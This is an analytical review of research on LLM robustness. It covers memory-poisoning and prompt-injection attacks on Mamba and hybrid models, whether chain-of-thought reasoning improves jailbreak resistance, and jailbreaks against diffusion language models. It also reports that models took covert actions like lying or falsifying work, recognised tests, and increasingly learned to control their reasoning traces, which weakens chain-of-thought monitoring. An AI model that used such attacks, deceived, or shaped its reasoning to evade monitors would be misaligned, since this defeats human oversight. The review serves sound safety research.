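*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) analyses the problem using the spectral radius, ρ, which is the fraction of the longest-lasting part of the memory retained at each step. When ρ is near 1, the length of the memory is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), so a drop from 0.99 to 0.98 halves it. An attack using the model's gradients lowered ρ from 0.98 to 0.32 and cut accuracy by 42 to 53 points on tasks including recall, mathematics and programming. The theory is a loose guide to actual memory, since it allows a horizon of over a million tokens where experiments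 found at most about a thousand.

### Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b

To measure the damage, Le Mercier and colleagues built a benchmark, RoBench-25, from the abstracts of 120 recent machine learning papers. A model read one abstract, then a poisoning phrase, then six unrelated abstracts, and answered two true-or-false questions about the first. The score sets guessing to 0 and a perfect result to 1:

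score = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5, with negative values counted as 0

The study compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. Neither had further training to follow instructions, so this is close to a matched comparison. The study also included SmolLM3-3B, a more capable transformer trained to follow instructions, and Jamba-1.7-Mini, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid in which seven of every eight layers are Mamba layers.

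| Model | Design | No attack | Average over seven phrases | Worst phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | State-space | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |

Mamba lost 62 percent of its score. Its accuracy fell from about 62 percent to 55, where guessing would get 50. Five of the seven phrases caused a statistically significant drop. A phrase with a harmless meaning reduced accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for a similar phrase about deletion, so the drop wasn't just a response to an instruction to forget.

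Pythia didn't get worse, but its score was already so low that it could hardly fall. Even under attack, Mamba scored higher than Pythia did without one. Le Mercier and colleagues added SmolLM3 to address this, and argue that the contrast must be architectural because transformers at both the bottom and the top of the scale were unaffected. The comparison helps, but SmolLM3 differs from Mamba in its training as well as its design, and a model with a perfect score may be able to lose some information without getting easy questions wrong. The researchers know of no instruction-trained Mamba of similar size to compare it with. There is good evidence that the phrases harm Mamba, but weaker evidence that an equally capable transformer with the same training would be unharmed.

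Some information seems to survive the attack, although the paper calls the loss irreversible. When the researchers added a reminder before the questions to remember the first abstract, Mamba's average score under attack rose from 0.091 to 0.165. Without an attack, the reminder raised the score by much less, from 0.242 to 0.275.

A scoring error inflated the correlation of −0.97 that Le Mercier and colleagues report between Mamba's score and the strength of the signal in one of its middle layers. As they explain elsewhere, a parsing fault can cut the first letter off correct answers after one of the seven phrases, giving a false score of zero. The corrected scores in their table give a correlation of only −0.1 to −0.4, depending on the instructions used, and setting that phrase's score back to zero restores the −0.97. They describe the layer as part of the mechanism, and it may still matter,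 because a string designed to strengthen its signal did more damage than six of the seven phrases.

Mamba-2, a later version, resisted the original phrases better. A search guided by another language model then tried 95 new phrases, and 37 of them brought Mamba-2's score to 0. This was a small drop, because the model had scored only 0.117 without an attack, or about 56 percent accuracy.

### Hybrids

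Companies that use state-space layers in large language models often combine them with attention, which can recover information the state-space layers have lost. The seven phrases barely affected Jamba, one of these hybrids. An optimised string reduced its score to 0, though, and the paper's abstract says that pure transformers don't collapse this way. But the same string also reduced the score of Pythia, a pure transformer, to 0. It contained a control token that can also disrupt attention, and the researchers accept that the string's effect probably isn't specific to state-space memory.

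Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, with 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, was also largely unaffected. Six phrases left its score at or above the normal 0.892, and one lowered it to 0.683. The researchers did not run the kind of targeted search that had worked against Mamba-2, so a more effective attack may exist.

The main evidence against hybrids comes from prompt injection, in which the text a model processes contains instructions meant to hijack it. Adding a prefix similar to the poisoning phrases raised the attack success rate on the hybrid Jamba from 49.0 to 74.3 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, the rate rose from 40.3 to 51.0 percent, and on the larger Llama-3.3-70B it fell from 27.2 to 16.5 percent.

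Le Mercier and colleagues see this as evidence of a weakness specific to state-space models, but the prefix had several parts. Used alone, the part that most resembles the poisoning phrases multiplied the success rate by 1.46 on both Jamba and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The full prefix lowered the rate on the large Llama because of a different part, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The models were also trained differently, so Jamba's higher rate can't confidently be attributed to its memory.

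The same group's later paper, *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026), is more cautious about poisoning alone. It rates the effect on hybrids as negligible, the same as for transformers, but keeps the "high" rating for poisoning combined with prompt injection.

### Watching the memory for attacks

A compact state may at least be easy to monitor. *CLASP* describes a detector that runs text through Mamba and looks for unusual activity before another model reads the text. On 2,483 résumés with inserted phrases, it reached a document-level F1 score of 99.3 percent. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. The detector averaged 91.6 percent on types of phrase it had not trained on. Bonetto's monitor, which tracks the spectral radius directly, scored 96.1 percent against ordinary attacks and 84.2 percent against the strongest attackers who adapted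 to it.

Fast forgetting can also be useful. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector whose memory is designed to fade, so that small disturbances die out. In one test, a 100-step gradient attack on 20 jailbreaks failed to get any of them past the detector. The average detection score fell only from 3.681 to 3.675, and the threshold was zero. The detector may be very stable, or the limit on the attacker's changes may have been too tight to test it.

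## Does reasoning before answering make a model safer?

Since late 2024, leading AI companies have trained language models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI reported that its first such models resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models, and resisted many attacks better when they reasoned for longer. Later tests also found that longer reasoning helped when a model had a clear rule to follow. Results for harmful requests were mixed, and several open models refused them less often with reasoning switched on. Readable reasoning can also help people notice that a model is about to misbehave, but measurements from 2026 suggest this advantage may be shrinking.

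### How a model reasons before it answers

An autoregressive model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it starts its answer immediately, it must decide whether to help within the few steps that produce the first words. A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then bases its answer on both the request and that reasoning. Each token in the chain adds computation, and later tokens can draw on everything written before them.

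Reasoning comes mostly from training rather than architecture, but the claim that it makes models safer is similar to the claims made about new architectures. In both cases, a general change in how models produce answers is supposed to make them harder to misuse.

Reasoning before answering could plausibly make a model safer because the model has room to restate what the user wants, recall the rule that applies and compare the two. This could help when a harmful request is disguised or closely resembles an acceptable one. In an example that OpenAI published, its model o1 decoded a disguised request in its chain of thought, identified the attempt to trick it, went through the policy on helping people break the law, and refused.

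### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) announced a new kind of safety training for the company's reasoning models. OpenAI blamed earlier failures partly on models having to respond instantly and having to work out the underlying rules from large sets of labelled examples.

The new method teaches the rules directly. Developers first train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. They then give it many requests, each with the relevant safety rules, and collect its reasoning and answers. A second model, which can see the rules, filters out poor examples. The developers delete the rules from the remaining examples and train the first model on those examples, so it learns to recall the rules and apply them. Finally, the second model scores new answers, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to favour answers that score highly.

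OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. The rate of wrongful refusals matters because a model could resist every jailbreak by refusing every request.

These results support combining reasoning with new safety training, but they can't show how much each contributed. The competing models came from other companies, with their own data and training. GPT-4o was a closer match, but o1 differed from it in both reasoning and safety training. According to its system card, o1 also kept OpenAI's earlier refusal training and its use of separate moderation models for the most extreme content.

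Another limitation was that the jailbreaks had essentially been designed for models without this training, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Deliberative Alignment*, a largely favourable review of the method's narrow aim. He expected new jailbreaks aimed at o1's chains of thought.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) provides better evidence on the separate effect of reasoning. It studied models that had learned to reason from harmless material, such as ordinary problems unrelated to safety. This training made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and their reasoning sometimes played down the harm. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training data largely fixed the problem, and the models kept their reasoning ability.

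Even models trained to reason about safety sometimes behave unsafely. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examined weaker models that had learned from the reasoning of stronger ones, and traced their remaining unsafe behaviour to the base model. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* used deliberative alignment to reduce covert actions, such as lying or falsifying work, in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. These actions became much rarer but did not disappear. Part of the improvement probably came from the models recognising that they were being tested, and later training for other abilities eroded the gains.

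### Giving the same model more time

A cleaner way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to keep the model fixed and change how long it reasons, so that differences in safety training cannot explain any change in robustness. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They did not train the models against the attacks or give them any information about the attacks.

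Many of the tests used mathematics problems. The attacker controlled part of each input, which the model was told to ignore, and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. Anyone can check whether such an attack worked, whereas people often disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Other tests covered clear written rules, web pages with hostile instructions in them, altered pictures and requests for harmful information.

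The attacks varied in strength. One exploited a model's tendency to continue patterns in its input. In another, a second language model had up to 25 attempts to attack the model and could learn from each failure. The researchers also ran a white-box attack that used gradients to adjust the numbers representing the input inside the model, which an ordinary user cannot do.

On the mathematics problems, the success rate of an attack of any given strength tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. It also reached zero in most settings of the web-page test. In a few cases the success rate rose at first, probably because a model that reasoned very little could not carry out the attacker's instructions either. Longer reasoning helped against the white-box attack on nearly all tasks, but a sufficiently powerful version of the attack still worked at the levels tested.

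Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content policies at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they were facing. They collected 20 successful attacks at each level, then tried each attack at the other four levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
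| Share of attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The middle three levels showed no clear order, and with only 20 successes per level, small differences mean little. Of the 80 attacks carried over from other levels, about 29 worked at the lowest level and 15 at the highest. The reduction is useful, but much less dramatic than the results for mathematics.

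Zaremba and colleagues reported the exceptions. When the second language model attacked requests for harmful information, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. They attributed this to ambiguity, because the attacker often removed any sign of bad intent and obtained information with both innocent and harmful uses. The automatic judge counted this as a success even though OpenAI's policies might allow it. That explanation is reasonable, but safety training has to deal with many such requests.

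The researchers also found two weaknesses specific to reasoning. An attacker could get a model to reason less, which made o1-mini in particular more vulnerable, although developers can watch for unusually short reasoning. A model could also get stuck in long, unproductive loops. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. Harder cases may lead to longer reasoning, so this doesn't show that the length caused the failures.

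According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model needs to separate instructions from other text, have good rules, know those rules and apply them to unfamiliar cases in order to respond safely under attack. They claimed progress only on the last of these, and more time to reason cannot fix a loophole in the rules.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from users, so the 2025 experiments counted only final answers. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the benefit extended to open models and whether it held when an attacker could also read the reasoning.

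The experiments used 12 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi families and a safety-trained offshoot of R1. Each model had a reasoning budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens. The software stopped the model's reasoning at the budget and prompted the model to continue if it finished early.

Wu and colleagues got results similar to OpenAI's when they counted only final answers. In a test of prompt injection, Alibaba's QwQ-32B ignored hostile instructions about 35 percent of the time with the smallest reasoning budget and 75 percent with the largest. The rate at which it protected a secret in its instructions rose from about 60 to 80 percent. They credited the gain against prompt injection mainly to an explicit instruction not to follow commands in the supplied text, which longer reasoning helped the model obey. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70 percent of harmful requests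 regardless of the budget.

The trend reversed when the researchers checked the reasoning itself for forbidden material, with scores falling as the reasoning grew longer. In the prompt-injection test, the share of R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning chains that passed fell from about 90 percent at 100 tokens to below 20 percent at 16,000. Its score for protecting secrets fell by roughly 60 percent. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20 to 40 percent.

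Wu and colleagues offered a simple explanation. If every token has at least a probability *p* of exposing something harmful, whatever came before it, then for a chain of *L* tokens

P(harmful content appears) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

Suppose, for illustration, that each token independently has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing harmful content. A chain of 100 tokens then has about a 10 percent chance of exposing some (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and a chain of 2,000 tokens has about an 86 percent chance.

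Real tokens are not independent. A model's remaining reasoning may carry almost no risk if it recognises early on that a request is harmful, but the next few tokens may be very risky if it has started working out a harmful answer. Risk also varies between requests. Suppose half of them carry no risk and the other half carry 0.2 percent per token, which keeps the average at 0.1 percent. The chance of exposure for a random request is then about 9 percent at 100 tokens, nearly the same as before, but only 49 percent at 2,000.

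The measured declines on harmful requests fit this better than a constant risk, which would have brought nearly every model close to total failure by 16,000 tokens. Part of the argument holds even without independence, because extending a chain can add harmful content but cannot remove what an attacker has already read.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants, as Wu and colleagues point out. If the reasoning reveals a secret or detailed harmful instructions, that is a real failure even if the final answer withholds them. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to control what the model does, so a hostile command that appears only in the reasoning may cause no damage.

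Some safety methods put harmful material in the reasoning on purpose. Cao, Xu and colleagues train a model to draft an answer in its reasoning and then check whether the draft is safe to give. This can work only if the user never sees the draft.

Some risks remain even when the reasoning is hidden. Many newer models can call software tools while they reason, so a bad step can have consequences before the final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this with models that had no real tools. When they raised the reasoning budget from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of tests in which Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls fell from 100 to about 87 percent. They also cite a public competition in which participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

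### The same model with reasoning on and off

Some models can answer with or without reasoning, so researchers can compare the two modes using the same parameters. Li and colleagues tested ten such models and found that reasoning tended to make them less safe on plain harmful requests. The table gives the share of unsafe responses from four of the models on one set of requests.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning, final answer only | Reasoning, steps or answer |
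|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |

Li and colleagues say that reasoning tripled Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe output, but that figure includes unsafe material in the reasoning steps. In final answers alone, the rate slightly less than doubled. Reasoning made GLM-4.5-Air safer by either measure.

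Reasoning helped more consistently against attacks that write the start of a model's reply and exploit its tendency to continue the text. Under the strongest of these attacks, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B responded unsafely to 35.2 percent of one set of requests without extended reasoning and to none with it. Examples in the paper show models identifying the problem partway through their reasoning and changing course.

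Results were less encouraging when the jailbreak was in the request itself. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the 2025 study's, tested three published jailbreaks on Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.6. Both models refused almost every plain harmful request, with or without reasoning. Across the three jailbreaks, reasoning reduced the average refusal rate from about 75 to 57 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 81 to 65 percent for GLM-4.6. The study also compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, but these are different models, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

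The paper's broader claim of "alignment collapse" is weaker because it rests partly on accuracy in mathematics. Adding irrelevant text to the problems lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 2.1 points without reasoning and by 6.7 points with the longest reasoning. But with reasoning, the model started from a higher accuracy and still scored 25.0 percent on the altered problems, compared with 20.8 percent without reasoning on the original ones.

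A higher refusal rate is not always an improvement, because the model may also be refusing more harmless requests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open models on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones, using difficult requests because the models already did well on the standard sets. For each request, it compared the majority outcome of 32 answers with reasoning and 32 without. Reasoning left the outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of requests, and no model improved on both kinds. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-reasoning tended to comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse both more often.

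Additional safety training mostly shifted the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. One method reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with the difficult harmful requests from 86.9 to 30.9 percent, but raised its refusal of harmless ones from 6.0 to 44.6 percent. These open models therefore did not reproduce the improvement on both measures that OpenAI had reported for o1, although none of the methods tested was OpenAI's own.

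Published figures for commercial models are harder to interpret. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave success rates for prompt injection in several settings. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. The tasks differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to reasoning.

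GPT-5 offers a somewhat fairer comparison than o1 and GPT-4o did, because OpenAI gave all the GPT-5 models, with and without reasoning, the same new style of safety training. In its later system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports performance as a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score. A curve like this for jailbreaks and wrongful refusals would show directly how much reasoning contributes to a model's safety.

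### Can people monitor a model by reading its reasoning?

Written reasoning could also improve safety because people or software can read it and intervene. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argued that a model may need to use written text as working memory on hard tasks, so its plans are likely to appear there. The paper described this as a real but fragile opportunity. It warned that monitors would miss some misbehaviour, and that changes in training or architecture could make the reasoning less informative.

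Monitoring works best if the written steps reflect what drives the answer. Ri and colleagues tested this for refusals by training a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier predicted eventual refusals with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, even though the first word itself gave almost no indication of the outcome.

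An early decision may not be a problem, since many requests are obvious, so the researchers also looked at chains of thought that seemed to swing, for example from leaning towards refusal to compliance. Between 15 and 34 percent of chains contained such a swing. The researchers cut each of these chains off before and after the swing and generated 100 final answers from each point. In 71 to 92 percent of cases, the swing made no statistically significant difference to how often the model refused.

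These chains of thought were a poor guide to how the model reached its decision, because they often read like careful deliberation after the outcome was practically settled. But when a swing in the reasoning did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so the reasoning was not meaningless.

These results cover moderately sized open models and only the decision to refuse or comply. Ri and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which researchers could often read a model's final answer from its internal state early on for easy questions, but much less often for hard ones. That pattern fits the argument for monitoring a model's written reasoning, which is strongest when the model cannot finish a task without it.

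Monitoring also depends on the model not adjusting its reasoning to suit the reader. In 2026, OpenAI began measuring "controllability", a model's ability to deliberately shape its chain of thought. A lower score is better for monitoring. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in shaping its reasoning in 0.3 percent of cases when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

OpenAI found such low scores reassuring but said it did not know why they were low or whether they would stay low. It also warned that a low score cannot guarantee useful monitoring. For instance, training that rewards reasoning for looking good could make the text less informative, and OpenAI has committed not to apply such pressure directly.

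The rate did not stay low. Forkast, citing the system card, reported 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. Forkast called this an improvement, but it is a setback for monitoring. The figure for GPT-5.4 may come from different test settings, so the three numbers do not form a reliable trend. Anthropic's models have moved in a similar direction, and the company described its 2026 model Claude Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable it had tested at controlling the contents of its extended thinking.

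If a model can control its reasoning, reasoning that looks clean is weaker evidence of good behaviour, whether or not the model uses this ability to mislead anyone. OpenAI warned in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the limits of monitoring.

GPT-6 Astra may also be harder to monitor because of its architecture. Forkast reports that the model uses "recurrent depth" and that its traces are much less legible than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such designs generally pass information through the same layers several times before writing a token, which lets a model do more of its work without putting it into words.

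## Do diffusion language models filter out unsafe answers as they write?

Diffusion language models fill in an answer over several steps, working on many positions at once, instead of writing from left to right as autoregressive models do. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Oxford and other institutions argued that these steps gradually remove unsafe content, and called this a "safety blessing". Diffusion models do resist many jailbreaks designed for autoregressive models. But there is little evidence that the way they write is the reason, and attacks designed for diffusion models had reached high success rates seven months before the paper.

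### How masked diffusion writes an answer

LLaDA and Dream, the open models in most of the studies below, use masked diffusion. In training, the software hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. To write an answer, the software places a row of hidden positions, called masks, after the user's request. It then repeats three operations:

1. The model predicts a token for every masked position at once, using the request and any tokens already in place to the left or right.
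2. The software keeps the predictions in which the model is most confident.
3. It masks the other positions again.

The answer is finished when no masks remain. A model asked for the capital of France might fill in "Paris" first and then the rest of the sentence around it. If the answer has 128 positions and the model takes 32 steps, it fills an average of four positions per step. An autoregressive model would need 128 steps, which is why diffusion models can be faster.

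*DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, in which the software cannot change a token once it has kept it. Only the predictions for masked positions can change from one step to the next. Many models also split a long answer into blocks and complete each block before starting another.

### The argument for a "safety blessing"

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, claimed that this way of writing gives a model "intrinsic robustness" against jailbreaks designed for autoregressive models. Their argument uses a distance to safety, D, which is the probability that the text at a given step is not safe:

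D = 1 − P(the text is safe)

They assume that every step shrinks this distance by some factor α:

D(next) ≤ α · D(now), where α is at least 0 and less than 1

The factor can differ from step to step. Applying the assumption *n* times gives

D(final) ≤ α₁ · α₂ · … · αₙ · D(start)

He and colleagues used 32 steps in their experiments. If α is 0.9 at every step, at most 0.9³², or about 3 percent, of the initial distance remains at the end. If α is 0.99, the limit is about 72 percent. For an attack that starts with D at 0.8, the chance of a safe answer is guaranteed to be at least about 97 percent when α is 0.9, but only about 42 percent when α is 0.99.

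The result therefore depends on α, and the proof doesn't give a value for it. The proof assumes that each step makes the text safer and only multiplies the factors for each step together. Requiring α to be less than 1 doesn't guarantee that the distance vanishes over many steps. Suppose the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, each closer to 1 than the last. After 32 steps, about 52 percent of the distance can remain, and the upper bound stays above 50 percent however many steps follow.

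He and colleagues call the assumption a hypothesis and justify it by describing each step as a move towards text to which the model assigns a high probability. After safety training, a refusal should be the most probable response to a harmful request, so the steps should lead towards one. On that reasoning, the model's safety comes from training, and the steps only help it produce a refusal.

A comparison of models before and after this training supports that reading. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful requests to the raw version of LLaDA and the version trained to follow instructions. The raw version gave unsafe answers 86.3 percent of the time and the trained version 1.3 percent. For Dream, the rates were 66.5 and 1.9 percent. Both versions of each model write by the same process, so the process alone did not filter out unsafe answers. The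 exact rates for raw models are uncertain because such models often ramble instead of answering. In *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used different requests and a different judge, and measured 0 percent for raw LLaDA but 58 percent for raw MMaDA, a third diffusion model.

### What a falling distance means

He and colleagues also tried to measure the distance D by sampling answers at each step and calculating the share that contained none of 28 phrases typical of refusals. They tested LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA, under GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for text that makes a model comply. The average distance fell over the steps. In one example, a refusal replaced an early word of agreement.

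But D can fall without any such correction. A fully masked answer contains no refusal yet, so by the formal definition D starts at 1. If a model then writes 84 refusals and 16 harmful answers, D falls to 0.16, even if every answer was heading for its final outcome from the first step. D would also fall as an autoregressive model wrote its refusals, because that model starts with no text either. He and colleagues measured D only in diffusion models, so their results don't show whether the decline has anything to do with diffusion.

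The list of phrases is also a poor test of safety. It includes "Hello!" and "illegal", so harmful instructions with a warning that the act is illegal would count as safe. The list can also overstate how often attacks succeed. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model keeps revising the request. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, PAIR got LLaDA to answer without using any of the listed phrases 66 percent of the time, but GPT-4o judged only 18 percent of the attempts successful.

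The pattern is also not very consistent across models. On LLaDA-1.5, D stayed high under ReNeLLM, an older attack that works fairly well on diffusion models. He and colleagues took this as a sign that the attack escapes the filtering. But their appendix shows that D fell under the same attack on the original LLaDA, where the attack succeeded 63 percent of the time.

They also estimated α at each step by dividing one distance by the one before it, and multiplied the results. The product was well below 1 for attacks that usually failed and close to 1 for attacks that usually worked. But the intermediate distances cancel:

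(D₁ / D₀) · (D₂ / D₁) · … · (Dₙ / Dₙ₋₁) = Dₙ / D₀

The product depends only on the first and last distances, so a value near 1 means that the model seldom ended up refusing. The success rates had already shown that, and the product doesn't explain why.

A better test would keep the model and the attack fixed and change the number of steps, much as Zaremba et al. changed how long a reasoning model could think. If the steps filter out unsafe text, more steps should make the attack succeed less often. He et al. varied the number of steps only for their own attack, which kept a high success rate at 16, 32 and 64 steps.

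### Old attacks on a new design

The main comparison with autoregressive models is also weak. GCG succeeded 16 percent of the time on LLaDA-1.5 and about 50 percent of the time on Llama-3-8B, an autoregressive model of similar size. He and colleagues took the Llama figure from another paper, and the two models had different training data and safety training. To make the comparison fairer, they also forced LLaDA-1.5 to write strictly from left to right, but this removed one of the design's main distinguishing features, the freedom to fill positions in any order.

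In a second comparison, three other attacks succeeded less often on diffusion models than on GPT-4o, whose training also differed in unknown ways. The paper by He and colleagues cites earlier work as showing that existing jailbreaks are "substantially less effective" on diffusion models. But one of the cited papers, *The Devil Behind the Mask* (Wen, Qu and colleagues, 2025), described the resistance of four diffusion models as "comparable" to that of two autoregressive ones, and attributed the diffusion models' resistance to their safety training.

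The diffusion models also differ greatly in how well they resist harmful requests. In Wen and colleagues' tests on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, plain requests succeeded 17.7 percent of the time on LLaDA, 29.0 percent on MMaDA and never on Dream. Dream was also the safest of the four models against older attacks, although its developers built it from the parameters of an autoregressive model. If the resistance came from diffusion itself, it should not vary this much between the models, so differences in training probably explain much of it.

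Some attacks designed for autoregressive models seem not to work properly on diffusion models. In *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the original and an adapted version of one such automated attack, AutoDAN, on four diffusion models. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench.

| Model | Plain request | AutoDAN, unchanged | AutoDAN, adapted |
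|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct | 17.7% | 11.5% | 76.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 76.5% |
| Dream | 0.0% | 6.5% | 76.5% |
| MMaDA | 29.0% | 0.8% | 61.3% |

On three of the four models, the unchanged attack succeeded less often than a plain request. This is a warning sign that the attack may be a poor test of the models, much like the gradient attacks on image classifiers that did worse than random guessing. Zhang and colleagues had found the same pattern on raw MMaDA, where plain requests succeeded 58 percent of the time, GCG 31 percent and PAIR 2 percent. The models may also have learned to recognise well-known jailbreaks, in which case part of the resistance is real but comes from training.

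The increase from 11.5 to 76.0 percent reflects the adapted attacker's greater power as well as the adaptation itself. The adapted attack uses diffusion models' ability to fill gaps in supplied text, which is useful for editing. It also starts with fragments of a harmful answer that the attacker has already obtained from another model. A high success rate therefore shows that the diffusion model's safety training does not cover this kind of input, but the attacker may learn little new.

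Gan and colleagues accept that the resistance to unchanged attacks is real, though uneven. This is close to the position of He and colleagues, who claimed resistance only to attacks designed for autoregressive models. They disagree about whether to call this robustness. In July 2025, Zhang and colleagues had concluded that diffusion models resisted old attacks because the attacks weren't suited to them, not because the models were robust.

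### Attacks designed for diffusion models

Zhang and colleagues based their conclusion on their own attack, which exploits the way a diffusion model writes all parts of an answer at once. It succeeded between 86 and 97 percent of the time on four models, as judged by a language model. Wen and colleagues published another attack the same month. It relies on the way the model fills each gap to fit the text on both sides, and its stronger version succeeded between 47 and 61 percent of the time on HarmBench.

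He and colleagues knew of both attacks when they named the safety blessing in February 2026, but set them aside as white-box attacks because the attacker has to control part of the answer or of the writing process. The distinction is fair, since a company can refuse to let users fill gaps in an answer, and an attacker who can only send ordinary requests then can't use either method.

So He and colleagues looked for an attack that needs nothing more than ordinary requests. ReNeLLM had worked better than the other old attacks, and when they removed one of its two main components, its success rate on LLaDA dropped from 63 to 9 percent. The component exploits a model's tendency to complete whatever structure surrounds a request. They extended it into an attack of its own and measured these success rates, with a language model as judge:

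| Model | Plain request, JailbreakBench | New attack, JailbreakBench | New attack, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 15% | 86% | 78% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 10% | 87% | 79% |
| Dream | 0% | 33% | 14% |

The attack needs no second model or repeated attempts. On the two LLaDA models, it did better than Wen and colleagues' attack, which needs more access. It did much worse on Dream, which counts somewhat in Dream's favor. But all three models generate text by the same basic method, so that method can't explain why Dream resisted better.

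These numbers depend heavily on the test. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, and Wang and colleagues both reran the attack by Wen and colleagues. The next table gives the attack's success rate on JailbreakBench in four papers.

| Study | Judge | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 81% | 90% |
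| Gan and colleagues | Llama Guard 4 | 70% | 74% |
| Lee and colleagues | Average of Llama Guard 4 and GPT-OSS-20B | 85.5% | 35.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | 8% | 5% |

The judge is probably not the only cause of the spread, because the papers may also differ in how the attack was built or how the models were run. A reader who saw only the last row would think these models were nearly immune to the attack.

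### Early tokens steer the whole answer

In experiments with early tokens, early disturbances did the most harm. If every step moved the answer closer to safety, early disturbances should do the least harm, because the most steps remain to correct them.

Once the software running LLaDA keeps a token, every later prediction has to fit around it. Li and colleagues forced single words into the model's answers. An early word of agreement raised the success rate of plain harmful requests by 76.9 percentage points, and an early "Sorry" lowered the success rate of jailbreaks by 24.3 points. When they then gave the model 64 steps and varied when "Sorry" was inserted, inserting it early reduced the success rate by 22.6 points more than inserting it midway.

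Wang and colleagues separated when a token appears from where it appears in the answer. An autoregressive model writes tokens in order, but a diffusion model can fix a word near the end of an answer before it has written the beginning. Before the first step, they placed a short phrase of agreement at different points in the answer. This raised LLaDA's rate of unsafe answers from 1.3 percent to 93.9 percent when the phrase was at the start, and to 29.7 percent when it was three-quarters of the way through. Dream was less sensitive, with rates of 74.1 and 5.1 percent for the same two positions. Placing a refusal phrase at the start lowered raw LLaDA's rate from 86.3 to 7.7 percent.

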